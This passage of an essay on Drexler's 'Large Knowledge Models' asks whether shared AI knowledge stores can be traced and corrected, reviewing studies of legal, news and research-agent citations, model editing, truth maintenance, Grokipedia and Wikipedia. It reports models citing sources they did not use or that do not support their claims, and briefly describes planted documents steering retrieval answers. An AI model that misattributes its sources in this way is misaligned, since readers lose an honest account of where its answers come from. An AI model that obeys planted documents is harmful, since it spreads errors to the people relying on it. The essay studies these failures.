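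The case for keeping machine reasoning in human language is that people can check it directly. Suppose a medical system concludes that drug A is safe for people with kidney disease and stores its reason in English: "The second trial included 40 such patients, and none became ill." A doctor could object that 40 is too few. If the system stored that reason as vectors, the doctor would see only another model's translation, which might leave out the number of patients.

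The richness that Drexler values is part of the difficulty. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold up to 65,536 bits, while one token from a vocabulary of 131,072 conveys at most 17 bits. Models don't use all of that capacity for meaning, but it leaves a lot of room for information that an English translation omits. That information might include harmless nuance, but also errors or plans that people would want to stop.

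Written reasoning isn't fully reliable either. A model can be influenced by something it doesn't mention, and systems that write mainly for each other might develop a shorthand that people can't follow. Requiring text doesn't solve these problems, but people can question and test it without first having to trust a translation.

Drexler could reply, as *Large Knowledge Models* argues, that ideas lose some of their meaning each time a system rewrites them as text. This is plausible for ideas that are hard to put into words, such as the exact look of a skin rash. But current systems that use vectors can lose details of ordinary facts. CLaRa loses detail as compression increases, and KBLaM can lose exact names and numbers. Although vectors can in principle express more than text, they can be less precise in practice because full sets of them take a lot of memory and computation to store and read.

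Keeping the text as well would take little extra space. In the earlier example, 400 bytes of text would add less than 1% to the 51,200 bytes of compressed vectors. A store could require systems to write each new conclusion in English before encoding it, and allow vector-only entries only for content that words describe badly, such as images. People could then edit the text, and software would rebuild the vectors from it.

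The text and vector copies could still disagree. If a compressor dropped "except on sale items" from a refund rule, the model would miss an exception that a person could still read in the text. Operators would need to test for this by asking the model questions with only the vectors available and comparing its answers with the text. One question should be whether a customer can return a jumper bought in a sale.

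## Can answers be traced to the store and corrected there?

A store that people can inspect and correct is useful only if the answers come from it. Suppose a shop's chatbot gives the refund period as 14 days and cites the refund policy. The policy may not contain that figure. Even if it does, the chatbot may have produced the figure from its training and then found a page that agreed. If the shop changes the policy to 21 days, the chatbot may still answer 14.

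Researchers have tested whether cited sources support a model's claims, whether the model used those sources, and whether changing a source changes the answer. When models receive a changed passage, they usually answer according to it, but they often cite pages that don't support what they wrote.

### Does the cited source support the claim?

LexisNexis advertised its AI research tool as giving "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 legal questions to three commercial tools that search legal databases and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim.

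LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately with valid citations and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, which wrote longer answers, was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI but gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a search tool.

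Many of the errors involved real cases. For example, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against unauthorised camping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*, which discusses that law only because the court was striking it down. Software that looked for matching words would probably have accepted the citation. To catch the error, a checker has to understand what the court decided. The tests were run in spring 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version soon after, so the percentages are out of date.

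The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a larger test, run with the BBC, of answers about news. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers, including citations that didn't support the claim and answers with no sources. Gemini had such problems in 72% of its answers and the other three in 15–24%, so the average depends heavily on Gemini.

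In May 2025, the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT who the Pope was, and it named Francis, who had died the month before. For the details of his election, it cited Wikipedia's page about Yle. The journalists had asked the assistants to use material from the journalists' own broadcasters where possible, which may explain this citation and may have made good sourcing harder than in normal use. The assistants also improved in the BBC's own tests, where the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37% in about six months.

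Newer tests cover deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, gave 130 research questions to 14 models. Software then opened each cited page, and a language model judged whether the page supported the claim. These are five of the results:

| Model | Link works | Page is on the right topic | Page supports the claim |
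|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a few links will nearly always find a working page about the right subject, and may wrongly conclude that the claims are reliable.

More searching made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims that the cited page supported fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. They suggest that models mix up facts from different pages when they have to combine many of them. If so, a very large store could make citation harder even if every entry were correct.

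The scoring was strict, however. If a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, and any uncertain case counted as a failure. Other tests have given quite different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) mentions one in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and another in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. No single percentage describes how accurate AI citations are, because the results depend heavily on the questions and on what counts as support.

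Ordinary conversations have similar problems. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) combines user-donated chat histories with controlled tests. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14–53% of the claims were supported only by search results that the answer never cited. At least 15–20% of all claims had no support in any page that the search returned or the answer cited, so they probably came from the model's weights. Those claims were also less accurate. In ChatGPT's answers, their factuality score averaged 2.84, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the citation next to them.

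A single sentence can combine claims from a page with claims from the model's memory. *CiteEval* (2025) gives the example of a sentence that explains what a network hub and a network switch do and ends with one citation. The cited source covers only the hub. The model apparently supplied the explanation of the switch from memory, but a reader would naturally assume that the citation covers both.

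### Did the model use the source it cites?

Even a citation that supports its claim can give a false impression of where the claim came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped cause the model to make the statement.

For example, nearly every language model has learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany. A model could answer from memory and then cite a retrieved page that states the same fact. The citation would be correct but unfaithful, and it would look exactly like a faithful one. The paper calls this post-rationalization.

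Some systems are built in a way that guarantees it. They write the whole answer first and then search for pages to attach to it, so those pages can't have influenced the answer. Other systems retrieve documents first but still add the citations late. Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained for retrieval, worked in four steps:

1. Predict which of the retrieved documents are relevant.
2. Predict which of them to cite.
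3. Write an answer without citations.
4. Write the answer again with citations.

The documents are in the model's context at the third step, so it may well use them. But the answer already exists by the fourth step, and the model can add a citation wherever it finds matching words.

Magesh and colleagues suspected that Westlaw's tool also added citations in a second pass that left out overruled cases. Some of its answers stated a rule from an overruled case without any citation. If so, the tool was omitting citations for the claims that lawyers most needed to check.

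If a model answers from its weights and then looks for a supporting page, correcting that page may not change the answer. The model may also pass over pages that contradict the answer it already has. These problems matter more for a shared store than for someone who only wants to verify one answer. That person can still check the answer against the page, and human scholars often remember a fact first and look up the reference later.

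To test whether Command R+ cited documents for superficial reasons, Wallat and colleagues took short phrases for which it had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to the end of other documents, and asked the same questions again. When the model repeated the phrase, it cited the altered document for it 12% of the time if that document had been chosen at random, 57% if the model had earlier identified the document as relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

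The result shows that the model chose citations partly by matching words. It is weaker evidence about where the answers came from, because the model still had the original source in its context and could have used it. The 57% comes from documents that the researchers had altered to attract citations, so it is not an estimate of the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful.

Training models to search better doesn't seem to fix the problem. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compares three search agents with the models they were built from. Developers had trained the agents with reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers. The agents' citations were not measurably more faithful than those of the original models. On one set of questions, for example, an agent called Search-R1 post-rationalized 4.3 percentage points more often than its original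 model, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.5 points less to 9.7 points more. This isn't surprising, because the training didn't reward agents for citing the passages they had actually used to write each sentence.

A more direct test is to change a fact in one passage and measure how the answer changes. *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally* (2026) reports this test on 418 cited answers to questions that required combining several facts. Changing the value in the passage containing the answer shifted the model's output by an average of 36.1 nats, compared with 0.04 for an unrelated passage. Nats are natural-logarithm units, so a shift of 36 nats changes a probability by a factor of more than 10¹⁵. By this test, 1.5% of citations were decorative, meaning that the cited passage had no real effect on the answer.

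The opposite fault was much more common, with 20.7% of the passages that did affect the answer having no citation. Passages that connect one fact to another were the most likely to go uncited. They mattered in 76% of cases, but the model cited them in only 30%.

For the earlier question about Ivory Lee Brown's nephew, a system might cite the page with Adrian Peterson's yards but not the page that identifies him as the nephew. If the uncited page were wrong, the answer would be about the wrong player, and a reader who checked the citation would not find the error. Standard citation checks would also miss it, because they only test whether the cited page supports the final sentence.

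The figures from these experiments are very different but compatible. One is how often planted phrases misled a particular model, and the other is how often a cited passage made no difference to the answer. Together they suggest that a model can draw heavily on the documents it receives and still be unreliable at identifying which ones it used.

### Does changing the source change the answer?

*Cited but Unused* (2026) describes a way to test whether a model used the retrieved passages to answer a question. Researchers find a value, such as a date, that appears in both the answer and the passages. They replace it with a false value everywhere in the passages, including the titles, and ask the question again. If the model gives the new value, it used the passages, and if it gives the old one, it relied on memory. The researchers discard cases where the model gives both values or neither, and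 questions that already contain the value.

One test is to see what a model does when the retrieved passages and its memory disagree. When they agree, either could be enough to produce the answer, and people can't tell from the answer alone which one did. This also matters for correcting a store. If a shop changes a 30-day period to 14 days on its page, the model has a new figure to follow, but if the shop just deletes the page, the model may go back to the 30 days it learned in training. An entry stating that the 30-day period has ended is therefore safer than no entry.

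Lewis and colleagues' 2020 experiment with lists of world leaders had already shown that replacing a store could change many answers. *ClashEval* (2024) measures what models did when the context and their memory gave different answers and only one was right:

| Model | Followed the context when only the context was right | Followed the context when only memory was right | Kept to memory when only memory was right |
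|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90% | 31% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet | 88% | 40% | 44% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 86% | 49% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 61% | 33% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84% | 63% | 24% |

All five models usually followed a correct document that contradicted their own answer. They differed far more in how often they followed a false one. GPT-4o replaced a correct answer with the document's false one about twice as often as Claude Opus did.

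Whether a model should follow the store depends on how reliable the store is. Let p be the share of conflicts in which the store is right, a the model's accuracy in those conflicts, and b its accuracy when memory is right. Then:

accuracy in conflicts = p × a + (1 − p) × b

For Claude Opus, a is about 0.90 and b about 0.59. If the store is right in 90% of conflicts, Opus answers 87% of them correctly, while a model that always follows the store answers 90% correctly. If the store is right in only half of them, Opus gets 74% and the other model 50%. The two do equally well when the store is right about 86% of the time. The operator of a carefully maintained medical store might therefore want a model that always follows it, but that model would be a poor choice for searching the open web.

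These models are old, and current ones may behave differently. The 2026 test with changed values suggests that models still follow their documents closely. When the researchers planted facts that the model couldn't have learned in training, its output shifted by 40.7 nats, only slightly more than the 36.1 for ordinary facts. Whatever the model remembered about the ordinary facts made little difference. This helps people who want to correct a store, but it also means that errors in the store are likely to appear in the answers.

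A model trained to distrust surprising entries may reject corrections, such as a new refund period, as well as errors, because both can contradict what it learned in training. Provenance can help, since an entry that gives its date, the rule it replaces and the person who approved it is more credible than a bare "14 days". However, someone trying to corrupt the store could fake those details.

Drexler argues that people could correct many agents by editing one entry. This would work only if the search returns the corrected entry and the models follow it even when it conflicts with what they learned in training.

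### Correcting the weights instead

Developers can also try to correct the fact inside the model. The simplest method is to fine-tune the model on examples with the new answer. Model editing, a more precise method, calculates a small change to particular weights so that the model gives a new answer to one question, ideally without changing its other answers. ROME and MEMIT, both from 2022, are well-known examples.

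They treat part of the network as a kind of lookup table, which receives a vector k for the subject of the question and returns a vector for the answer. In the simplest version, the smallest change to the weights that corrects the answer for k also changes the output for any other input j:

change for j = (new answer − old answer) × (k · j) / (k · k)

If k and j have the same length, the last part is their cosine. The edit doesn't affect an input at right angles to k. But if the vector for "exchange period" has a cosine of 0.5 with the one for "refund period", half of the edit also applies to "exchange period", even if the shop hasn't changed its exchange rules.

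The side effects of edits add up. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two random vectors typically have a cosine of about 1/64, so one edit barely affects an unrelated fact. If the side effects are independent, their total grows with the square root of the number of edits. After 4,096 edits the total would be 64 × 1/64 = 1, as large as the effect of a deliberate edit. Real subjects are often more alike than random vectors, so problems can begin much earlier. ROME limits the damage by protecting common inputs, and MEMIT spreads thousands of simultaneous edits over several layers. Even so, a long series of edits can undo earlier corrections and eventually damage the model's general abilities.

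An edit can also be too narrow. Suppose developers change the shop's refund period in the weights from 30 days to 14. The model answers "14 days" when someone asks for the refund period. But it may still tell a customer who bought a jumper 20 days ago that they have ten days left, because the edit didn't change whatever the model uses to answer that question. Researchers use the term "ripple effects" for the other answers that should change after an edit. A model that reads the new policy in its context can work out that the customer is six days too late.

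Each model also needs its own edit, so correcting a fact that 20 models use means making and testing 20 changes instead of one. Editing weights does have the advantage of working when the model doesn't search. It is probably best as a supplement to a store, for a few serious errors that models keep repeating from memory.

### When the store contains conclusions

A store has ripple effects of its own if AI systems write their conclusions into it. Suppose a survey gives the weight limit of a bridge as 40 tonnes. The true limit is 14, and someone misheard "fourteen" as "forty". A fire engine weighs 18 tonnes. Over the following month, AI systems read the survey and add three entries to the store:

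| Entry | Recorded reasons | After someone deletes the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fire engines can cross the bridge | The survey and a list of vehicle weights | No longer has a complete reason |
| 2. The quickest route to the school is over the bridge and takes 6 minutes | Entry 1 and a road map | No longer has a complete reason |
| 3. The village doesn't need its own fire station | Entry 2 and an 8-minute target, or the same target and a report that crews from the next town arrive in 7 minutes | Still has one complete reason |

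An engineer discovers the mistake and deletes the survey, but all three entries stay in the store. A dispatcher then asks for the quickest route to the school, and the system recommends the bridge, citing entry 2. The entry supports the answer, the model used it, and editing it would change the answer. The system therefore passes all three tests, even though its route sends a fire engine onto a bridge that can't carry it.

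As with the retracted drug trial, software can prevent this by following the provenance links forward from the survey. In the 1970s, AI researchers developed programs for this called truth maintenance systems. These programs keep an entry only if at least one of its recorded reasons is still complete. With the survey gone, entry 1 loses its only reason, and so does entry 2. Entry 3 stays because the crews from the next town don't use the bridge. Deleting everything that had ever depended on the survey would have removed entry 3 too, even though it still had good support.

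Spreadsheets do something similar whenever someone changes a number, because each formula refers to the cells it uses. Ordinary RAG software can remove a deleted document from the index, but it has no standard step for finding conclusions that a system drew from the document earlier and saved elsewhere. This causes little trouble while the store holds only documents that people wrote, but it becomes serious when AI agents save their own notes and summaries for later use, as Drexler's proposals require on a very large scale.

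Adding the links would be easy if systems could identify what they had used. But if a system records only the passages it cites, and misses about 20.7% of those that matter, a chain of three links is complete only about half the time (0.793³ ≈ 0.50). The software would often fail to trace the survey to the conclusions that depend on it.

Recording every page that the search returned would close most of these gaps, but it would create many false links. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT's searches returned about 7.5 pages for every one it cited. Each conclusion would be linked to many pages that played no part in it, and a correction to any of them would trigger a review of the conclusion. A store could reduce this work by testing each link, for example by changing a value in the page and checking whether the conclusion changes, but it would have to rerun the model for every page.

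Links can also break when several AI agents work together. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) compares deep research systems to a game of telephone, because agents summarise what they read and pass the summaries on. In AI-Q, a system from Nvidia, 84.7% of the errors in final reports arose in the main agent, which coordinates the others, and most of those errors involved citations. If systems lose track of sources within a single report, they will have more trouble tracking them in a store that many systems write to for years.

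A store can avoid much of this by keeping fewer conclusions. If the system works out the quickest route again each time someone asks, correcting the survey corrects every later answer that relies on it, and no outdated route remains in the store to mislead anyone. This takes more computation, and it would be impractical to repeat weeks of work for every question. The store would need to keep the reasons for conclusions that took that long as carefully as the conclusions themselves.

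## Who writes to a shared store, and can it be kept accurate?

A mistake stays in a store until someone who is allowed to edit the entry notices it. In a company's own store, finding mistakes is a job for the staff. A store that thousands of AI systems read and improve, as Drexler proposes, also needs rules about who may write to it, enough people or software to check what is written, and money for this work.

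By late 2026, AI systems read from several huge shared stores but wrote to very few. The best-known store written by AI is Grokipedia, an online encyclopaedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. It took much of its text from Wikipedia, and in 2026 it went five months without corrections.

### What AI systems share

| Store | Who writes the entries | Which AI systems can read it | How an outsider gets a mistake corrected |
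|---|---|---|---|
| A company's private index | Its staff and software | Those the company connects | Ask the company |
| The open web | Anyone with a website | Any that can search the web | Ask the owner of each site |
| Wikipedia and Wikidata | Volunteers | Any | Edit the entry |
| Grokipedia | The language model Grok | Any that can search the web | Suggest a change, which Grok reviews |

AI systems cite Wikipedia about 70 times as often as Grokipedia, according to figures from the marketing-software firm Ahrefs reported in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026). Ahrefs found roughly 25 million citations of Wikipedia across AI systems and about 356,000 of Grokipedia.

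Around 24,000 volunteers a month work on Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia and a knowledge graph with about 119 million entries. In October 2025, Wikimedia Deutschland opened the Wikidata Embedding Project, a free vector database made from Wikidata's statements. Developers can search it by meaning, keyword or both (Wikimedia Deutschland, *Toward Reliable Generative AIs*, 2025). The readable statements stay in Wikidata, so a volunteer who corrects a birth date there corrects the main copy, and software can rebuild the vector from it.

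The limits of stored vectors favour a design with a readable main copy and vectors as an index, and this project is close to that design. It is far from a Large Knowledge Model, though. The project lets AI systems read Wikidata, but volunteers still maintain the contents, which are mostly short facts such as a person's birthplace. The vectors also depend on one company's embedding model.

### Connecting to a store and sharing one

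AI applications can reach many stores through one standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. A store's owner runs a program called a server. An AI application gets a list of what the server offers, sends a request in the standard format, and adds the reply to the model's context.

MCP spread quickly. McCaffrey's *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (2026) describes it as the standard way to connect AI agents to outside tools and data. A year after MCP's release, Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* reported more than 10,000 active public servers. By November 2026 the protocol's registry listed 64,935, according to *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, though a registry can list servers that hardly anyone uses. Use grew even faster at OpenAI, whose systems made 98 times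 as many calls through MCP in August 2026 as in January, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026).

These figures measure connections, but systems can use the same kind of connection without sharing any knowledge. Suppose ten shops each run an MCP server with their own copy of the consumer law on refunds, and one chatbot can read all ten. When the law changes, each shop has to correct its own copy, and until they all finish, the chatbot's answer depends on which server it uses. If all the servers drew on one government database, a single correction would reach every customer. MCP works equally well in both cases, but to share an entry the shops would still have to agree on who may change it, what its terms mean and which version is current.

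### What happens when a machine writes the encyclopaedia

AI agents already write small stores for themselves. Coding agents, for example, often keep a text file of notes about a project and read it at the start of the next session. If an agent writes down the wrong command for running the tests, every later session begins with that mistake, but a programmer can open the file and fix it. Usually only one person or team depends on such a file.

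Grokipedia is a much larger test of whether machines can be literate in Drexler's sense, meaning able to write things worth keeping. It opened in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles and had over 6 million by August 2026. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected nearly all of the launch articles and compared them with Wikipedia's. A notice on 56% of them said that Grok had adapted the article from Wikipedia, and these were on average 90% similar to the Wikipedia versions, measured by cosine similarity between embeddings. The rest averaged 77%, but some of them were also copies. For example, Grokipedia's article on an Indian power station had no notice but contained the same error as Wikipedia's, "Commissioned on 1996".

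Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) found in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* that Grok tended to leave the most popular pages unchanged and to rewrite those with many references or recent disputes between editors. Readers of the rewritten pages see a single finished text without those disputes. On the political and conspiracy-related topics the study examined, the two versions mostly agreed about who did what to whom, and differed more in the language of praise and conflict.

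In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, the journalist Bill Adair (2026) checked Grokipedia's entry about his own career and counted 32 errors in 5,600 words, or about one every 175 words. Only seven were details that Grok seemed to have invented. A second article merged him with a baseball manager of the same name. Wikipedia's 700-word article about him had no errors, but he thought it stressed trivial events and left out any criticism of his work. He concluded that AI is good at finding obscure details and context that Wikipedia lacks, but bad at writing them up. His count covers one person's biography, so it doesn't give an error rate for all of Grokipedia.

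*LLMpedia* comes closer to measuring one, for a different machine-written encyclopaedia. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had language models write articles entirely from their weights, with no searching. The models began with the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then wrote about the subjects linked in that article, and so on. GPT-5 mini alone produced about a million articles. Another model then split a sample of articles into separate claims and compared them with Wikipedia:

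- Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims.
- It contradicted 1.2%.
- It couldn't settle the other 30.5%.

Among the claims that Wikipedia could settle, about 98% were right (68.4 ÷ 69.6). The other claims are harder to judge, and they matter because a new store is most useful when it contains things the old one doesn't. About 43% of the subjects had no Wikipedia article. For those with usable evidence on a list of trusted websites, the evidence supported 57.6% of the claims. The model therefore added the most new material on the subjects where its claims were hardest to check. A leading model of late 2026 would probably do much better than GPT-5 mini, but someone would still have to check the claims that no other source covers.

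The same research compared LLMpedia with Grokipedia on 1,000 heavily edited subjects. LLMpedia was more factual, even though Grokipedia's wording was about twice as similar to Wikipedia's. Grokipedia evidently added mistakes despite staying close to a good source.

### Weak sources and slanted wording

Grokipedia's articles are so long that they cite about twice as many sources as Wikipedia's, but the sources are worse. Triedman and Mantzarlis compared the two using Wikipedia editors' ratings of publications. Sources rated generally reliable made up 12.7% of Wikipedia's citations and 7.7% of Grokipedia's. At least one blacklisted source appeared in 0.6% of Wikipedia's articles and 5.5% of Grokipedia's. The editors' ratings naturally favour Wikipedia, and Triedman works part-time for a Wikimedia company, but ratings from outside Wikipedia gave a similar result.

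Studies disagree on whether Grokipedia uses academic sources more than Wikipedia does. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 19 academic websites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sites and only two among Wikipedia's. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) compared articles on the same subjects and found that academic sources made up a smaller share of Grokipedia's citations in most pairs. In a September 2026 sample of 200 core encyclopaedia subjects, the same was true of 88% of pairs. Comparing matching articles gives a better idea of what a reader of any one article will find. The matched comparison also showed that Grokipedia cites fewer sources per thousand words, so more of its text has no source nearby.

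A bad source can do as much damage as an invented fact. Grokipedia's first entry on the researcher Renée DiResta said that her team had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 US election. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta writes that this was false and that the model had taken it from a published source she considers worthless. The claim would have passed a check that only compared the sentence with its cited source.

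Political slant is harder still to correct, because every sentence in a slanted article can be true. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026) compared biographies of 1,614 American politicians in Grokipedia and Wikipedia. For nine in ten Republicans, Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it. For Democrats this was true only about half the time. The author's apparent views follow the politician's in both encyclopaedias, but about twice as steeply in Grokipedia, so it gives the most conservative politicians more conservative biographies than Wikipedia does and the most liberal politicians more liberal ones. An editor who tried to remove the bias by moving every Grokipedia article slightly to the left would increase it in the biographies of the most liberal politicians.

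### Planted documents and returning errors

People also deliberately put false or misleading entries into stores. Security researchers have shown in experiments that a few planted documents can steer a system's answers to chosen questions, even when the store holds millions of others. A large store gives little protection because the model reads only the few passages that a search returns.

Publishers on the open web can influence chatbots' answers without hacking anything. The ratings company NewsGuard tested seven chatbots on US election questions in 2026. Of 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site made to look like a local newspaper, and only one identified such a site as partisan, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). NewsGuard has an interest in the problem because it sells labels that warn about such sites. An answer can also cite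 a partisan site for an accurate fact. But readers will probably trust an apparent local newspaper more than a campaign leaflet.

Publishing a correction on the web may not do much to stop models from repeating a false claim. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake images and false claims, and got misinformation both before and after it had published articles about them. The web has no single entry for a claim, so a fact check only adds another page, and a search can still find the false ones.

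Operators can defend a store by limiting who writes to it, giving more weight to sources with a good record, and requiring support from several sources before a system accepts a surprising claim. They can also keep every earlier version to undo bad changes. Limiting who writes is the most dependable defense, but if only a few trusted people can write to the store, many systems can no longer improve it.

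Honest mistakes can spread too if machines read what other machines have written. Someone might post a false claim about a scientist, Grokipedia might repeat it, and a chatbot might cite Grokipedia. If a journalist relied on the chatbot, Grokipedia's next version of the entry could cite the journalist's article, which would look like a better source than the original post. Grokipedia's 356,000 citations show that its text reaches other AI systems, but not how many of the cited passages were wrong.

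Whether such errors pile up depends on checking as well as on careful writing. In a simple model, each round of writing makes a further share n of the entries wrong, and checkers then correct a share c of all the wrong entries. The share of wrong entries settles at about:

n × (1 − c) / c

If each round adds errors to 2% of entries and checkers catch half of the wrong ones, about 2% of the store is wrong in the long run. If they catch only a fifth, about 8% is wrong. If they stop checking, the share of wrong entries rises by about two percentage points every round.

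Grokipedia became outdated when it stopped reviewing suggested edits. DiResta and Robertson found no decision on any suggested edit after late April 2026 across about 34,500 of its pages. Shortly after Grokipedia began accepting edits again at the end of September, Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *Briefing* that it named the wrong head of government for eight of ten countries that had changed leaders since the reviews stopped. It still listed Keir Starmer as the UK's prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July and Wikipedia had recorded the change the same day.

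### Who may edit, and who settles disputes

Anyone can edit a Wikipedia article directly or undo someone else's edit. Each page's history and the arguments about it are public. On Grokipedia, readers send suggestions to Grok, which accepts or rejects them and gives reasons.

The central reviewer had advantages while it worked. In the early months it decided half of all suggestions within about three minutes, and before the freeze it accepted 76.5% of factual updates. But when it stopped, 13,002 suggestions were left waiting, and no one else could act on them. Thirteen unpaid contributors had made 42.6% of all the suggestions from humans, and xAI didn't tell them what had happened.

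Grokipedia's record of changes also proved unreliable. Each suggestion was attached to a passage, and in March 2026 a mass rewrite seems to have removed many of those passages. The software then relabelled accepted suggestions as "rejected". The entry for the actress Prunella Scales had ten approved edits from its first week, and nine of them now appear as rejected, although the article seems to include their content. A shared store that lets machines rewrite whole entries would need to keep each claim's history attached to it as the wording changes.

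On 20 March 2026, editors of the English-language Wikipedia prohibited the use of language models "to generate or rewrite article content", as 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports. The earlier rule had covered only whole new articles. Editors may still use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, provided it adds no content, according to Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. They may also use one for translation. The German-language edition had already adopted a broader ban, with almost two-thirds of voters in favour, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

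Wikipedia's ban is a problem for Drexler's proposal because it keeps AI systems from contributing to the readable store they cite most. The ban is partly about quality, since editors found that machine-written text often broke the site's content rules, but the number of cases also overwhelmed them. Better models would improve the quality but could add to the editors' workload, because a model can write an article in a minute, while a volunteer may need an evening to check its sources.

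Human disagreement can improve a store. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026) cites research that found Wikipedia articles on contentious subjects tend to become better when their editors' political views are more polarised. This benefit depends on rules that keep the arguments fair. In 2026 Wikipedia's editors barred its co-founder Larry Sanger, who had tried to recruit followers to help change how the site represents different viewpoints. Britta Gustafson, a long-standing editor, defended the decision on the blog Techdirt, arguing that the rules already allow balanced articles and that writing them takes patience. She admitted that less prominent articles don't reliably get enough attention.

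*Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes similar rules for AI agents that share a knowledge base. An ordinary contribution goes in unless another agent objects. Contested or sensitive contributions go to a vote, in which agents with better reputations have more weight. An agent can dispute an existing entry only if its reputation is high enough. The number of disputes it can raise in a given period is also limited, so that it can't wear down its opponents with complaints. The rules include a bonus for novelty, because agents might otherwise contribute only bland entries that nobody would dispute.

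These rules would save effort because most entries would need no vote. But voting improves accuracy only if the voters make different mistakes. If five reviewers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 94% of the time. If all five are copies of one model and make the same errors, the majority is still right only 80% of the time, and four of the reviews waste computation. A store whose agents all come from one developer would therefore need some reviewers who are people or agents from other developers.

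### Who pays

Volunteers write Wikipedia and Wikidata, but servers and staff cost money, and many of the heaviest users are AI companies. In January 2026, Wikimedia Enterprise (2026), the commercial service for large users of Wikimedia data, named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners alongside Google.

Wikipedia also needs readers, since some of them become editors or donors. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) describes University of Washington research which found that Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, reduced Wikipedia's visits from search by about 5%. Google disputes how the researchers measured this. The loss is modest, but it shows how a system that answers from a store can weaken the community that maintains it.

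*Wikimedia Foundation Tries to Save Itself From Oblivion* (Wright, 2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, submitted a brief on 29 October 2026 in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft. The foundation accepts that training a model on copied pages can be fair use, which US law allows without permission. But it argues that a chatbot that fetches pages to answer a question must follow their licences and give credit, according to *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026). In early November the judge had not yet decided whether to accept the brief.

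Drexler expects the law to treat a Large Knowledge Model much like training, a review article or a search index. But systems would consult such a store each time they answered a question, which looks more like fetching pages than like training. If courts adopted this distinction, developers would have a legal reason to put knowledge into a model's weights, where they wouldn't have to credit its sources, even if knowledge in a store were easier to correct.

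### Do competing stores prevent a single point of failure?

In *Large Knowledge Models*, Drexler hopes that competing stores will prevent "single points of epistemic failure" and still converge on a shared picture of reality. Wikipedia and Grokipedia are a fair test of that hope. They have different owners, writers and rules, and Musk started Grokipedia because he thought Wikipedia was biased.

Competition did protect people from Grokipedia's freeze. Anyone who compared the two encyclopaedias on the UK's prime minister would have seen that they disagreed and could have looked further. It gives much less protection when the mistake starts in Wikipedia. Suppose one store copies a share s of its entries from another, mistakes included, and gets a share e of the rest wrong independently. If we assume that two wrong entries always agree, the share of the first store's mistakes that a comparison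 would miss is:

s + (1 − s) × e

If e is 2% and nothing is copied, the comparison misses 2% of the mistakes. If e stays at 2% and s is 56%, the share of Grokipedia's first articles with a notice of adaptation, the comparison misses about 57%. The real figure could be lower because Grok had revised some of those articles, or higher because it had also copied passages into articles without a notice.

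Two stores can also contain the same mistake without copying each other, if both rely on the same outside sources. The two encyclopaedias shared 57 of their 100 most-cited websites, so when they agree, it may often be because both relied on the same newspaper report.

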